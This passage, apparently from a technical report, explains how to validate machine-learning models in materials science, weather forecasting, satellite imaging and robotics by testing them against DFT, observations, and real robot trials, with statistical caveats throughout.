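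To separate the two explanations, they recomputed 1,105 old benchmark crystals with the new set-up. Because the population was the same, any difference had to come from the calculations. Of the 1,099 crystals whose calculations finished, 17 changed from stable to unstable and 13 changed the other way. The stable fraction differed by 0.4 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.6 to 1.4. The forecasts for these crystals were close to correct under either set of labels. They concluded that the population was responsible, following the rule they had registered beforehand.

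They also converted the new result to the old set-up. Let s be the share of old-stable crystals that the new set-up finds stable, f the corresponding share of old-unstable crystals, and π the stable fraction under the old set-up. The new set-up then finds a stable fraction of πs + (1 − π)f, so

π = (observed fraction − f) / (s − f).

The recomputed crystals gave s = 92 percent and f = 1.5 percent. When few crystals are stable, false positives outnumber missed stable crystals even if f is small. Applying the formula separately to three groups of candidates lowered the estimated stable fraction from 5.7 to 5.2 percent, which widened the gap to between 1.4 and 2.8 points.

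Part of the measured gap may come from the labels, because a DFT calculation can leave the atoms stuck in an arrangement that does not have the lowest energy. Kang and colleagues reran the calculations for 461 crystals near the hull or on the shortlist, starting the atoms from different positions, and found that 13 were stable. This raised the stable fraction of the random samples by 0.7 points and left a gap of 0.2 to 1.6 points, significant for only three of the eight potentials. They treat the 0.7 points as the largest possible correction, because the old labels also came from single calculations. A changed population is still the best explanation for the gap.

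The warehouse engineers could use the same method. If they replace their motion-tracking software between two test sessions, they should run the new software on the old footage before attributing any difference in results to the parcels.

### How many new labels a repair takes

Kang and colleagues recalibrated the forecasts on the 595 labels from the first random sample and froze the forecasts before computing labels for the second sample. The remaining errors ranged from −0.9 to 0.8 points, and none differed significantly from zero. Reweighting, which used no new labels, left the forecasts 0.3 to 1.4 points too high. Because a classifier could tell the old and new crystals apart almost perfectly, the effective sample size fell from 10,774 to about 545. Another method without new labels re-estimated the stable fraction from the forecasts themselves, but it overcorrected and left them 0.7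 to 2.5 points too low.

The advantage of new labels over reweighting is less certain than these ranges suggest, because a direct comparison showed no significant difference for any single potential. The benefit of new labels is clearer for the screens. A screen meant to keep 90 percent of the stable crystals kept only 74 to 85 percent when calibrated on the benchmark, but 88 to 95 percent when calibrated on the new labels.

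Recalibrating on 25 random labels made the forecast worse in 58 to 83 percent of draws, since such a sample contains only one or two stable crystals. With 200 labels, the typical error fell to between 0.6 and 1.2 points. Selecting a shortlist takes even more labels. With 198 calibration crystals, the smallest possible p-value is 1/199, so any list selected from 397 candidates at q = 10 percent must contain at least 20. Only 23 of those candidates were stable, and only one of six potentials produced a list.

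The labels also have to come from a random sample. In simulated searches, Kang and colleagues let the classifier choose which crystals to compute next, and found almost four times as many stable crystals as with random sampling. But when they recalibrated the classifier on its latest choices, it underestimated the number of stable crystals left in the pool by 76 to 80 percent. Methods that kept calibration separate from selection, for example by reserving a tenth of each batch for random picks, reduced the error to between 13 and 25 percent.

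The 100 top-ranked crystals in the registered test show how selection can concentrate errors. The forecast was 99.9 stable crystals, give or take 0.3, and DFT found 98. Both failures substituted tungsten for antimony in the same parent crystal. The classifier based on ORB-v3 had given each a 99.9 percent probability of being stable, while those based on three other potentials had given at most 1 percent. Running a second potential over a shortlist takes little compute and can catch such groups of related errors.

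### Atoms away from equilibrium

Stability concerns atoms that have settled, but people also use potentials to predict how ions move through a battery material or how a crystal behaves around a defect, where atoms sit in strained, high-energy positions. In *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning*, Deng, Choi and colleagues (2024) used DFT to test three potentials in such positions. They took 1,000 compounds absent from the training data, simulated each at 1,000 kelvin, picked ten high-energy arrangements per compound, and compared the predicted forces with the DFT forces.

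For more than 90 percent of the compounds, all three potentials predicted forces that were systematically weaker than the DFT forces. Deng and colleagues call this *softening* and attribute it to training data that mostly show atoms settling into their resting positions, where forces are small. The potentials also underestimated most surface and defect energies, and more than 90 percent of the highest vibration frequencies in 229 materials.

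In tests on 470 paths of magnesium ions through crystals, the best potential's energy barriers were off by 0.30 eV on average, and usually too low. Because the frequency of jumps depends exponentially on the barrier, a barrier 0.30 eV too low makes jumps look about 100,000 times too frequent at room temperature.

Since the error is systematic, part of it is easy to correct. For one lithium compound, CHGNet's forces were on average 0.859 times the DFT forces. Deng and colleagues multiplied the predicted energy by a single constant, fitted to one DFT calculation, and the ratio rose to 0.965. The average force error fell only from 0.190 to 0.166 eV per ångström, so most of it was not a uniform scaling error. Retraining all the weights on ten structures reduced the average force error to 0.125 eV per ångström. They measured both results on 100 held-out structures, because a corrected potential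 needs its own test.

Newer training data have reduced the problem. *Open Materials 2024 (OMat24) Inorganic Materials Dataset and Models* (2024) introduced a dataset with many atomic arrangements away from equilibrium. Potentials trained only on it showed less softening in energies, forces and vibrations, whatever their architecture. This fits Deng and colleagues' explanation, although the dataset is also much larger than its predecessors. Further training on atoms settling toward equilibrium seems to bring back some of the softening.

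Opinions differ on what problems remain. *Energy Underprediction from Symmetry in Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2025) argues that solid evidence for softening is still lacking and that its physical cause is unknown. The direct comparison of forces seems fairly solid, but the cause is harder to establish. Shuang (2025), in *Universal machine learning interatomic potentials poised to supplant DFT*, is optimistic about how well these potentials handle defects in metals and random alloys. *PFT* (2026) still treats softening as a common result of biased training data and proposes fine-tuning on vibrations.

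### How far to trust the reference

Of the 98 shortlisted crystals that were stable against the phases listed in the Materials Project, only 52 remained stable when Kang and colleagues added competing phases from Alexandria. In the second random sample, the added phases lowered the stable fraction from 5.8 to 1.7 percent, leaving the forecasts 5.2 to 6.2 points too high. The incomplete list of competing phases therefore mattered more than the change of population that the registered test was designed to measure.

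The DFT energies are uncertain as well. *How good are universal MLIPs for alloys?* (Hart and Pursley, 2026) compared three independent DFT databases on metallic crystals. For a typical crystal, the databases differed by 6 to 8 meV per atom, but a minority differed by far more, which raised the average difference to 16 to 30 meV per atom. The paper also tested 14 potentials on 1.45 million structures from AFLOW, a database which none of them had been trained on. After a correction for differences in the energy scale of each element, the best potential agreed with AFLOW as closely as another DFT database did. At that level of agreement, a tester can't tell whether a remaining difference comes from an error in the potential or in the reference.

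The three databases could agree with each other and still disagree with experiment, because they all use the same approximation for the interaction between electrons, known as PBE, and comparing them cannot reveal an error they share. Kang and colleagues recalculated 18 crystals with a different approximation, SCAN, and 12 changed from stable to unstable. This result is not typical, because they had chosen crystals whose labels depended heavily on empirical corrections. SCAN is also an approximation, so only laboratory measurements can show which answer is right. Without those measurements, we have no value for the second term in the bound at the start, and the guarantee covers only what DFT would predict.

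### Validation domain and domain of application

Engineers who simulate aircraft or medical devices have long had to state where such evidence applies. *Verification, Validation and Uncertainty Quantification (VVUQ)*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, separates two checks. Verification determines whether a program fits its mathematical description, and validation determines whether the model accurately represents the real application. For a potential, agreement with DFT is closer to verification, since DFT is itself a mathematical description of the material.

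According to ASME's *VVUQ Intro Module Part 3 Validation* (2025), a model's predictive capability depends partly on how its domain of intended use relates to its validation domain. The registered crystal test covered 50 elements and left out lithium, sodium, iron and sulphur, among others. Lithium battery materials therefore fall outside its validation domain, however many calculations the test contains. NAFEMS, an engineering simulation association, says on its *validation domain* page that predictions beyond the validated range are extrapolations, and that engineers must add extra uncertainty or run new experiments.

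The amount of evidence a model needs depends on the decision it will inform. ASME's *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling Through Verification and Validation* (2018), known as V&V 40, is a standard for physics-based models of medical devices. Its users first define the *context of use*, such as predicting the blood damage that a pump will cause, and then assess the risk. Slides published by NIBIB, an American biomedical research institute, describe this risk as a combination of the model's influence on the decision and the consequences of a wrong decision. The risk determines how much evidence the model needs. If that much evidence is unobtainable, the users may have to redefine the context of use.

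A downloaded network falls outside the formal scope of V&V 40, but the same procedure can be applied to it. A potential used only to choose which crystals to check next with DFT needs modest evidence, because a wrong prediction wastes only some computing time. The same potential would need far stronger evidence, including measurements, if its prediction were the only check before a laboratory heated an unfamiliar compound. Extrapolation is also riskier for a network than for a flow simulation, which is based on known equations, so extending the network to a new use requires new tests.

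## Tests against later observations: AI weather forecasts

Anyone can check a temperature forecast on the day it covers, whereas a laboratory may take years to make a predicted crystal. Most AI weather models are trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) made by combining historical observations with a physics-based model. Developers publish which years they trained on, so testers can choose later ones. For example, the rainfall study *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) starts its test of GraphCast in January 2022 because Google DeepMind had fine-tuned the model on data through 2021.

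When a model's training years are known, a tester can compare two ways of judging the same forecast. One uses a held-out score, which measures the model's average accuracy over a later year. The other is support reasoning, in which the tester checks whether the event lies within the range of the training data. Where the two disagree, the tester can use the observed weather to determine which was right.

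*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 73 studies, reports that the AI model GraphCast beat HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast, on 90 percent of 1,380 targets, such as temperature at a certain height three days ahead. However, *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) points out that reconstructions like ERA5 are used for both training and evaluation. These reconstructions combine observations with a physics-based model, so the tests still depend partly on that model.

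### Records beyond the training range

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, collected events that a check against the range of the training data would have flagged. For each calendar month and each land cell of a 0.25-degree grid, they took the highest temperature in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. Any higher temperature in the test years, 2018 and 2020, counted as a heat record. They defined cold and wind records similarly. The year 2020 alone had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

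They then compared HRES with three AI models: GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. Over all the data for 2020, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all three AI models predicted wind better at nearly all of them. But on the heat, cold and wind records alone, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time. The results for 2018 showed the same pattern.

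Both rankings can be true because records are so rare. The test covered 244,450 land cells twice a day in 2020, or about 179 million cases, and only about one in 1,100 was a heat record. If a model's typical error were 2 degrees in ordinary cases and 6 degrees for heat records, its root mean square error for the year would be only 2.007 degrees.

The AI models' errors also grew almost linearly with the margin by which an event broke the record. Their forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold records, as if each place had a soft cap near its training maximum. HRES had a roughly constant error on cold records and only a mild tendency to underestimate heat and wind. The AI models also tended to forecast records in the same places and at the same times, so agreement among them would have been weak evidence that a forecast was reliable, as in the ensemble where Jiménez and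 colleagues produced a shared bias.

There are far fewer independent events than records, because one heatwave can break records in thousands of neighbouring grid cells. The number of records also depends on the reference data. When Zhang and colleagues used ECMWF's operational analysis instead of ERA5, the number of wind records in 2020 rose from 53,345 to 338,235, possibly because the analysis has a finer resolution. HRES still performed best when all forecasts were compared with this analysis, but the analysis may favour HRES because it comes from ECMWF's forecasting system. Weather station observations would be a more neutral reference.

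The climate scientist Leonardo Olivetti notes in Tandon (2026), *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, that the three AI models also belong to an older generation. Each produces a single forecast, whereas newer models produce an ensemble of forecasts. According to Messori and colleagues, almost all tests on record-breaking weather have used the older kind, and independent tests of the newer models are largely lacking.

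### The forecaster's dilemma

Scoring a model only on days that turned out to be extreme can reward bad forecasting. Suppose that on a certain kind of morning, the afternoon has a 10 percent chance of reaching 40 degrees and otherwise stays at 30. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is

0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 30 = 31 degrees.

On the afternoons that reach 40 degrees, this forecast is 9 degrees too low. A rival who predicts 40 every day gets a perfect score on those afternoons but is wrong by 10 degrees on all the others. Statisticians call this the *forecaster's dilemma*. The warehouse engineers would face it if they scored the parcel network only on pushes that ended with a parcel in the walkway, because a network that always predicted a fall would get the best score.

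The dilemma is a serious objection to the results on record-breaking weather. Developers often train single-forecast AI models to minimise squared error, which pushes their forecasts towards the average of the possible outcomes. Such forecasts will look too moderate on days chosen for their extreme outcomes, even if the training data contained plenty of similar days.

Zhang and colleagues checked for this in several ways. They reported errors over all days, which would have exposed a model that exaggerated everything. They also measured *precision*, the share of forecast records that occurred, and *recall*, the share of actual records that the model forecast. A model that always predicts a record has perfect recall but very low precision. They raised or lowered all of a model's forecasts to trace how precision trades off against recall, which also compensates for a model that is overly cautious.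 HRES had higher precision than GraphCast at the same recall. Finally, they selected cases by the forecasts instead of the outcomes, keeping only those for which both HRES and the operational version of GraphCast had predicted a record. HRES was again more accurate, though on far fewer cases.

The gap between HRES and the AI models was widest at short lead times, when the outcome is least uncertain and forecasts should be pulled least towards an average. That pull alone therefore probably doesn't explain the gap, and difficulty with values beyond the training range is the better explanation.

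A tester can also emphasise extremes without selecting any days. The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) compares a whole forecast distribution with the outcome, and a weight can restrict it to the dangerous range:

score = ∫ w(z) × (F(z) − 1[y ≤ z])² dz.

F(z) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be at most z, and y is the temperature that occurred. The term in square brackets is 1 if y ≤ z and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. If w is 1 above 38 degrees and 0 below, then in the example a forecaster who gives the true probabilities averages 0.18, one who always predicts 30 averages 0.2, and one who always predicts 40 averages 1.8. Every day is scored, so false alarms raise the average score. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) uses a weighted score of this kind to compare HRES with the same three AI models.

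### Support at one place and support elsewhere

Weather that sets a record in one place may be ordinary in another. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether examples from other regions help a model forecast such records. They trained several versions of FourCastNet, an AI weather model, on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. For one version, they removed all Category 3 to 5 cyclones from the training data. For others, they removed only those in the North Atlantic or only those in the western Pacific. They tested the models on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

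The version trained without any strong cyclones could not forecast Category 5 storms. The versions whose training data left out strong cyclones in only one ocean basin could still forecast Category 5 storms there, evidently because they had learned from storms elsewhere. The study's 2024 preprint reports that all versions were about equally accurate on global weather, so a tester who looked only at the global score could not have told which version would miss a Category 5 storm.

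Dubai's flood of April 2024 is a natural experiment of the same kind. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, averaged the rain over a box of 100 by 100 kilometres around the city. The largest 12-hour total was 60 millimetres, while the largest in the training data for that box was 33. Support reasoning applied to Dubai alone would have warned against trusting any forecast of the storm. But five days ahead, GraphCast and AIFS, ECMWF's own AI model, both predicted more than 50 millimetres. GraphCast still predicted more than 40 at eight days. FuXi got the timing right but stayed below 33 millimetres at five days. (ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the storm well.)

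The training data contained many storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere with dynamics similar to the Dubai storm's and at least as much rain. To test whether GraphCast relied on them, Sun and colleagues capped the rain in those storms at 30 millimetres per 12 hours, left the Dubai data unchanged and trained the model further on the altered data. The model's rain forecast for Dubai fell to just above 30 millimetres. It still predicted the winds and pressures correctly, and its global scores over 72 test dates in 2024 barely changed.

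| Test | Comparable events at the same place in training | Comparable events elsewhere in training | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Category 5 storms, strong cyclones removed everywhere | No | No | Failed |
| Category 5 storms, strong cyclones removed from one basin | No | Yes | Skilful in that basin |
| Dubai 2024, original GraphCast | No | Yes | Over 50 of 60 mm |
| Dubai 2024, rain capped in similar storms elsewhere | No | No | Just over 30 of 60 mm |

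The capping experiment provides slightly weaker evidence than the removal of cyclones. GraphCast could have learned from the altered data that storms of this type never bring more than 30 millimetres, which is different from never having seen a strong one. The experiment does show that the Dubai forecast depended on what the model had learned about distant storms.

Measuring support separately at each location therefore gives a useful warning, but it is too strict for some events. It correctly flagged a group of forecasts with large errors in the study by Zhang and colleagues, but it would have wrongly rejected good forecasts for Dubai. A stricter definition of support, the smallest convex region that contains all the training points, is even less useful. Weather maps have so many dimensions that nearly every new one lies outside this region, yet AI models predict most of them well.

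Training data that includes comparable events from elsewhere doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts either. A temperature that breaks the July record in Siberia is ordinary for July in the Sahara, but the AI models still underestimated heat records across regions. Sun and colleagues also examined GraphCast's forecasts for the five wettest storms of Dubai's type from 2020 to 2023. The storms brought about 90 to 100 millimetres of rain in 12 hours, and the five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 millimetres, although the training data included a storm with 126 millimetres. Because the researchers picked these storms for their rainfall, the forecaster's dilemma accounts for some of the shortfall, and blurring accounts for some too.

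### Right place, wrong strength

Squared error discourages a model from predicting sharp peaks. Suppose a storm drops 10 millimetres of rain on one grid cell, and a model predicts the same amount for the cell next door. It is off by 10 millimetres in both cells, so its total squared error is 200. A model that predicts no rain scores 100, and one that predicts 5 millimetres in each cell scores 50. The first model gets the worst score even though it is the only one that predicts the storm's peak rainfall correctly.

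The best model by squared error can therefore be a poor choice for another purpose. Messori and colleagues describe a study of atmospheric rivers, the long bands of moist air that bring much of the heavy rain to the American west coast. The AI model Aurora had low errors on the individual weather variables but was the worst at detecting the rivers. In another case, AI models predicted the position of a violent cold front better than physics-based models three to four days ahead but did not reproduce its extreme drop in temperature.

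Ensemble models avoid much of the blurring, because each member can contain a sharp storm in a different place. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared three of them with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, IFS-ENS, on 178 tropical cyclones, 125 from 2021 to 2023 and 53 from 2025. For each storm, they turned the positions predicted by an ensemble's members into a probability map and scored the ensemble by the map's density at the storm's actual position.

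Google DeepMind's FGN did better than IFS-ENS on about 90 percent of the 41 scorable storms from 2025. Treating the storms as independent gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 77 to 97 percent. FGN also placed the strongest winds and lowest pressures more accurately. Its overall advantage, measured by CRPS, was larger around cyclones than over the whole globe, which is the opposite of what we would expect if AI models were good only at ordinary weather.

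However, FGN's peak winds were too weak. Its bias was similar to that of GenCast, an earlier ensemble model from the same company, although FGN located storms better. IFS-ENS's peak winds were within 10 percent of the reference on average. ERA5 underestimates cyclone winds. The developers fine-tuned both AI models on ECMWF's operational data, which has stronger winds, but the models still produced winds close to ERA5's. Chalumeau and colleagues suggest that earlier training on ERA5 may still be influencing the models, though the comparison cannot prove it.

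The 90 percent figure applies only to a selected set of storms. The researchers kept a storm only if every model had at least ten ensemble members that found it at five or more lead times, which excluded 12 of the 53 storms from 2025. They also started from cyclones that had actually reached hurricane strength, so the test does not count storms that a model predicted but that never formed. A coastal authority deciding whether to evacuate would need to know about those false alarms as well as the winds.

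### Hurricane forecasting in operation

Google DeepMind has since trained a model to predict the quantity that its earlier models got wrong. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes this model, WeatherNext Cyclones, which was trained on global weather data and a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. The weather data take up about 20 terabytes and the cyclone records only about 10 megabytes, but the records contain wind speeds, measured or estimated by experts, that the weather grid is too coarse to represent.

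The developers chose the model's design using storms from 2022, then kept that design fixed and tested it on storms from 2023 to 2025. For each test year, they retrained the model on data up to the end of the previous year. Over 2023 and 2024, its five-day forecasts of storm position were off by an average of 230 kilometres, compared with 370 for ECMWF's ensemble and 335 for GenCast. At three days, its error in maximum wind speed was 3.75 knots smaller than that of HAFS, a high-resolution American hurricane model. Much of the earlier models' weakness in predicting peak winds therefore probably came from their training data rather than from a general inability of AI models to represent strong storms.

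Rapid intensification, a rise in wind speed of at least 30 knots in 24 hours, remains difficult to forecast. Alet and colleagues score forecasts of it by dividing the number of correct predictions by the sum of correct predictions, misses and false alarms. The new model raised this score from just below 0.3 to 0.5, which means it still had as many misses and false alarms combined as correct predictions.

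The US National Hurricane Center received the model's experimental forecasts during the 2025 season, and its forecasters began using them in their official forecasts. The developers tested the model for 2025 in two basins, the North Atlantic and the eastern Pacific, where its track errors were again lower than those of ECMWF's ensemble and GenCast at every lead time.

The center has good reason to keep the physics-based models. In the tests by Alet and colleagues, adding the AI model to the center's usual average of several models reduced track errors by 28 percent and intensity errors by 6 percent. At long lead times, the usual average predicted intensity better than the AI model alone. Combining models can reduce errors because different models make different mistakes, some of which cancel out.

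### Satellite images under cloud

Pretrained networks that interpret satellite images raise the same issue in a form closer to the warehouse example. Users typically download such a network, leave its weights unchanged and train a small classifier on its output, for example to recognise types of land use. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 frozen networks, half of them pretrained on satellite or aerial images, and then degraded the test images with simulated clouds and sensor faults.

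The networks' ranking on clean images did little to predict their ranking once the degradation became moderately severe. Their confidence also became unreliable. On two collections of colour images, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 2 percentage points for both kinds of network when the images were clean. Under fairly heavy cloud, it grew to 25 points for networks pretrained on ordinary photographs and 44 points for those pretrained on satellite images. At the highest cloud level, average accuracy fell to 15 percent, but the classifiers remained so confident that a rule for withholding doubtful answers withheld almost none.

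These shifts are mild compared with moving to a new continent or sensor. Other researchers have tested both, but Lehmann and colleagues found that such studies nearly always report only accuracy. None of the 152 papers they checked on satellite-image models measured whether the model's confidence was justified. Someone who uses such a model in a new region therefore has some evidence about how often it may be wrong, but hardly any about whether its confidence will be lower when it is wrong.

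### Splitting the test by rarity

A score describes average performance on the quantity measured, over the cases included in the test. GraphCast had a lower temperature error than HRES over 2020 as a whole, but HRES had a lower error on the temperature records set that year. Both results are sound, and neither can replace the other. Messori and colleagues recommend reporting events inside and outside the training range separately, or at least grouping them by rarity, and comparing forecasts with observations that are independent of all the models.

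The first option requires knowledge of the training data. Without it, the owner of a downloaded network can't say which events exceed the network's training range, but can still group the test cases by how rare they are in the test data. For the parcel network, this could mean separate error rates for full cartons, half-empty parcels and half-empty parcels at the shelf edge. Each group then gets its own bound, like the bins in conformal prediction, instead of being averaged with the others.

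Each group also needs enough cases of its own, and they accumulate slowly. Chalumeau and colleagues counted 53 cyclones of hurricane strength in 2025. At that rate, it would take between five and six years to collect the 299 error-free cases needed to support an error rate of at most 1 percent. For the strongest tenth of those cyclones, it would take about 56 years. By then the developers would have replaced the model many times, and the climate would have changed.

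Researchers who train their own model can test it on rare events by withholding those events from training. Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026), in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, note that a random split does not test extrapolation, because both halves can contain equally extreme storms. They removed the 96 most extreme storm windows, including Hurricane Harvey, from the training data of StormGen, a model that generates rainfall sequences for southeast Texas. Given the first hours of a withheld storm, StormGen produced storms comparable to the real one. In a typical case, about a third of its 32 attempts came within a factor of 1.25 of both the duration and the peak intensity of the real storm.

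This is encouraging evidence that some models can go beyond their training data, unlike FourCastNet, which failed on Category 5 storms. But the researchers had set StormGen to produce an extreme storm, whereas a forecaster has to find out whether one is coming. The method also requires retraining, so the owner of a finished network cannot use it.

However finely testers divide the cases, the most extreme group has no upper limit. Zhang and colleagues could measure how the error grew with the margin by which a record was broken, but only up to the largest margins in their data. Extrapolating to larger margins assumes that the error keeps growing at the same rate.

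Researchers can construct such events. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used an optimiser to search for small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, that would turn it towards the American coast. The resulting storm followed a path like that of Hurricane Sandy in 2012, with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower. Emergency planners can use storms like this, and a tester can ask an AI model to forecast them, but no later observation will show whether the forecast was right. The tester would have to compare it with a physics-based simulation, so the result would again show only how closely the model agrees with the simulator.

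## Tests in closed loop: robot policies run in a learned model and in reality

A forecast of tomorrow's rain has no effect on the rain, but a robot that acts on a prediction changes what its camera sees next. A test of single predictions leaves this out. In a *closed-loop* test, the tester runs a robot policy inside the world model and compares how often it succeeds there with how often it succeeds on a real robot. (A policy is a program, usually a neural network, that turns camera images and an instruction into motor commands.)

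### How the loop works

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaWorld-1*, set out a protocol for video world models. In outline:

1. Run the policy on a real robot. Record the first camera image, the instruction and whether the task succeeded.
2. Show the policy the same first image and let it choose an action.
3. Let the world model generate the frames that should follow from this action.
4. Show the policy the generated frames in place of camera images, and repeat until the task ends.
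5. Judge from the generated video whether the task succeeded, and compare this with the real outcome.

Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, distinguish such closed-loop interaction from a rollout in which the actions are fixed in advance. The same model error can have very different effects in the two. Suppose the model draws a parcel two centimetres to the left of its true place. If the actions are fixed, the arm goes where it went in reality and may miss the drawn parcel. In closed loop, the policy reaches for the parcel where the model drew it, so the error may do no harm. But if the parcel vanishes for half a second, the policy may turn to another object and never return to the parcel, even though almost every frame was accurate. How much an error matters depends on how the policy reacts to it, which a score for single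 frames can't measure.

Ma and colleagues found that a model's usefulness for judging policies depended mainly on whether long rollouts stayed faithful to the actions, and much less on how realistic the video looked over a short time. They chained 324,000 generated segments from entries to a public competition into episodes of about 20 to 30 segments, and had people grade each episode for its outcome and visual quality.

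However, closed-loop tests give coarser results. Each run gives only one success or failure, and a model can reach the right outcome even if it gets the steps leading there wrong. Ma and colleagues' grading scale has a separate grade for episodes that end correctly although objects distort or collide unrealistically along the way.

### Gemini Robotics policies in Veo

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) further trained Veo 2, a general video generator from Google DeepMind, on robot recordings so that it generates four camera views from a sequence of arm positions. They compared eight policies, all versions of one Gemini Robotics model for a two-armed robot, on 80 combinations of scene and instruction from five tasks, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box. Each run lasted eight seconds, and people judged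 the generated videos. Including trials in altered scenes, the study used more than 1,600 real-world trials.

The model ranked the eight versions accurately, and its predicted success rates correlated strongly with the real ones but were consistently too low. The measured real rates are also uncertain. For a policy that succeeds half the time, the 95 percent margin of error after 80 trials is about 11 percentage points either way, so the real trials may rank two similar versions in the wrong order.

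The altered scenes are a more demanding test. An image editor added a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to pick up, and the team then rebuilt these scenes physically. For the best policy, the model predicted that the toys would do the least harm, the cloth more and the unfamiliar object the most, and the real trials showed the same order. The correlation across these conditions was 0.86, which means little with about four points, but the agreement on what makes the task hard is still useful. The generated videos also suggested a reason for many of the failures. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the policy went for a familiar banana instead.

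The team also searched for dangerous behaviour in generated scenes. In one, the instruction was to grab a red block quickly, and the gripper touched a person's hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop without first moving a pair of scissors out of the way. The robot did both again when the team restaged the scenes with props. The world model can be much less accurate for this use than for estimating a success rate, because a real trial can confirm each failure found. A search that finds no failures is little evidence that the policy is safe, since the model may be wrong in the very scenes where the robot would behave dangerously. Choromanski and colleagues show one video in which an object appears out of nowhere while the gripper is handling another, and they name contact with small objects as a remaining weakness.

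### RoboWorld and the choice of judge

In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) built their world model from Wan2.1, a video generator that anyone can download, and trained it further on DROID, a large public collection of robot recordings. They tested it on eight published policies from RoboArena, a benchmark in which a network of evaluators compares policies on real robots of the DROID type. Each run began with the first images of a real RoboArena episode and continued in closed loop for 30 seconds. The 4,186 runs took about 100 hours on one high-end processor and required no knowledge of Wan2.1's original training data.

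A language model that can read images, GPT-4o, watched frames from each run and gave a score from 0 to 5. The average scores had a correlation of 0.989 with the RoboArena leaderboard. This figure depends on who judges and how:

| Judge | Correlation, scores from 0 to 5 | Correlation, success rates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.989 | 0.901 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.944 | 0.876 |

The finer scale helps because it gives the policy partial credit when the world model fails. If the object dissolves as the gripper touches it, the run gets 3 points because the policy reached the right object. This avoids penalizing the policy for the model's failure, but the score no longer estimates how often the policy would succeed. It also leaves out everything that would have happened after contact, and Jeon and colleagues report that most of the model's failures begin at contact.

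The judge, GPT-4o, also makes errors. In about 100 runs that people scored too, its scores were about one point higher on average, and it sometimes recorded a success when nothing in the scene had moved. If it overscores every policy by the same amount, the correlation doesn't change.

Jeon and colleagues also edited the first images to look like a spacecraft, a mine tunnel and six other places where robot trials are impractical. The correlation with the earlier leaderboard was still 0.970, but that leaderboard included no trials in these settings. A model that ignored the new surroundings would have produced the same result. The Veo team's rebuilt scenes are better evidence about changed surroundings, even though the changes were smaller.

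### Replaying recorded actions

In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) present HF-WM, a world model based on a small version of Cosmos 3. They tested it on 90 real sessions from each of six RoboArena policies, 540 in total. HF-WM generated a video of each session from the first image and the actions the policy had carried out on the real robot, and GPT-5 judged the video. The predicted and real success rates correlated at 0.983 and differed by an average of 2.41 percentage points, or about two sessions in 90.

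This test is open-loop, because the policy chose its actions from real camera images and never saw a generated frame. It therefore measures whether the model predicts the consequences of given actions over a whole task, which is much more than one-step accuracy. But it cannot replace a real trial, because the actions have to be recorded in one. The recorded actions may also reveal part of the outcome. A robot that misses an object often reaches for it again, so a model can learn to associate a second reach with a failed grasp.

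Six policies are also very few for a correlation. The usual 95 percent interval uses Fisher's transformation,

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)),

which is approximately normal with standard error 1/√(K − 3) for K policies. With r = 0.983 and K = 6, z is 2.38, and the interval runs from 1.25 to 3.51. Converted back, this is a correlation between 0.85 and 1.00. For RoboWorld's eight policies, the interval is 0.94 to 1.00 with the finer scores and 0.54 to 0.98 with success rates. All these intervals treat the policies as independent draws from one population, whereas several of the policies are close relatives.

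### Completed tasks after failed grasps

Most robot recordings show people demonstrating a task successfully, so when a gripper closes, the object usually rises. A world model trained on them may generate a rising object even when the gripper has missed it. In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much this distorts the evaluation of policies. They ran four policies on three tasks for a two-armed robot, for a total of 240 episodes, then replayed the actions in two world models, the existing Ctrl-World and their own DreamTrue. People judged whether the task succeeded in each generated video without knowing which model had made it.

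| | Ctrl-World | DreamTrue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failures shown as successes (of 144) | 26 | 12 |
| Successes shown as failures (of 96) | 13 | 11 |
| Average bias in success rate | +5.4 points | +0.4 points |
| Average error in success rate | 12.9 points | 7.1 points |

The average error covers 24 combinations of task, policy and visual setting, with ten episodes each. Ctrl-World showed 18 percent of the failures as successes, and DreamTrue 8 percent. DreamTrue's bias is almost zero because its errors nearly cancelled out. It got 23 episodes wrong, 12 in one direction and 11 in the other.

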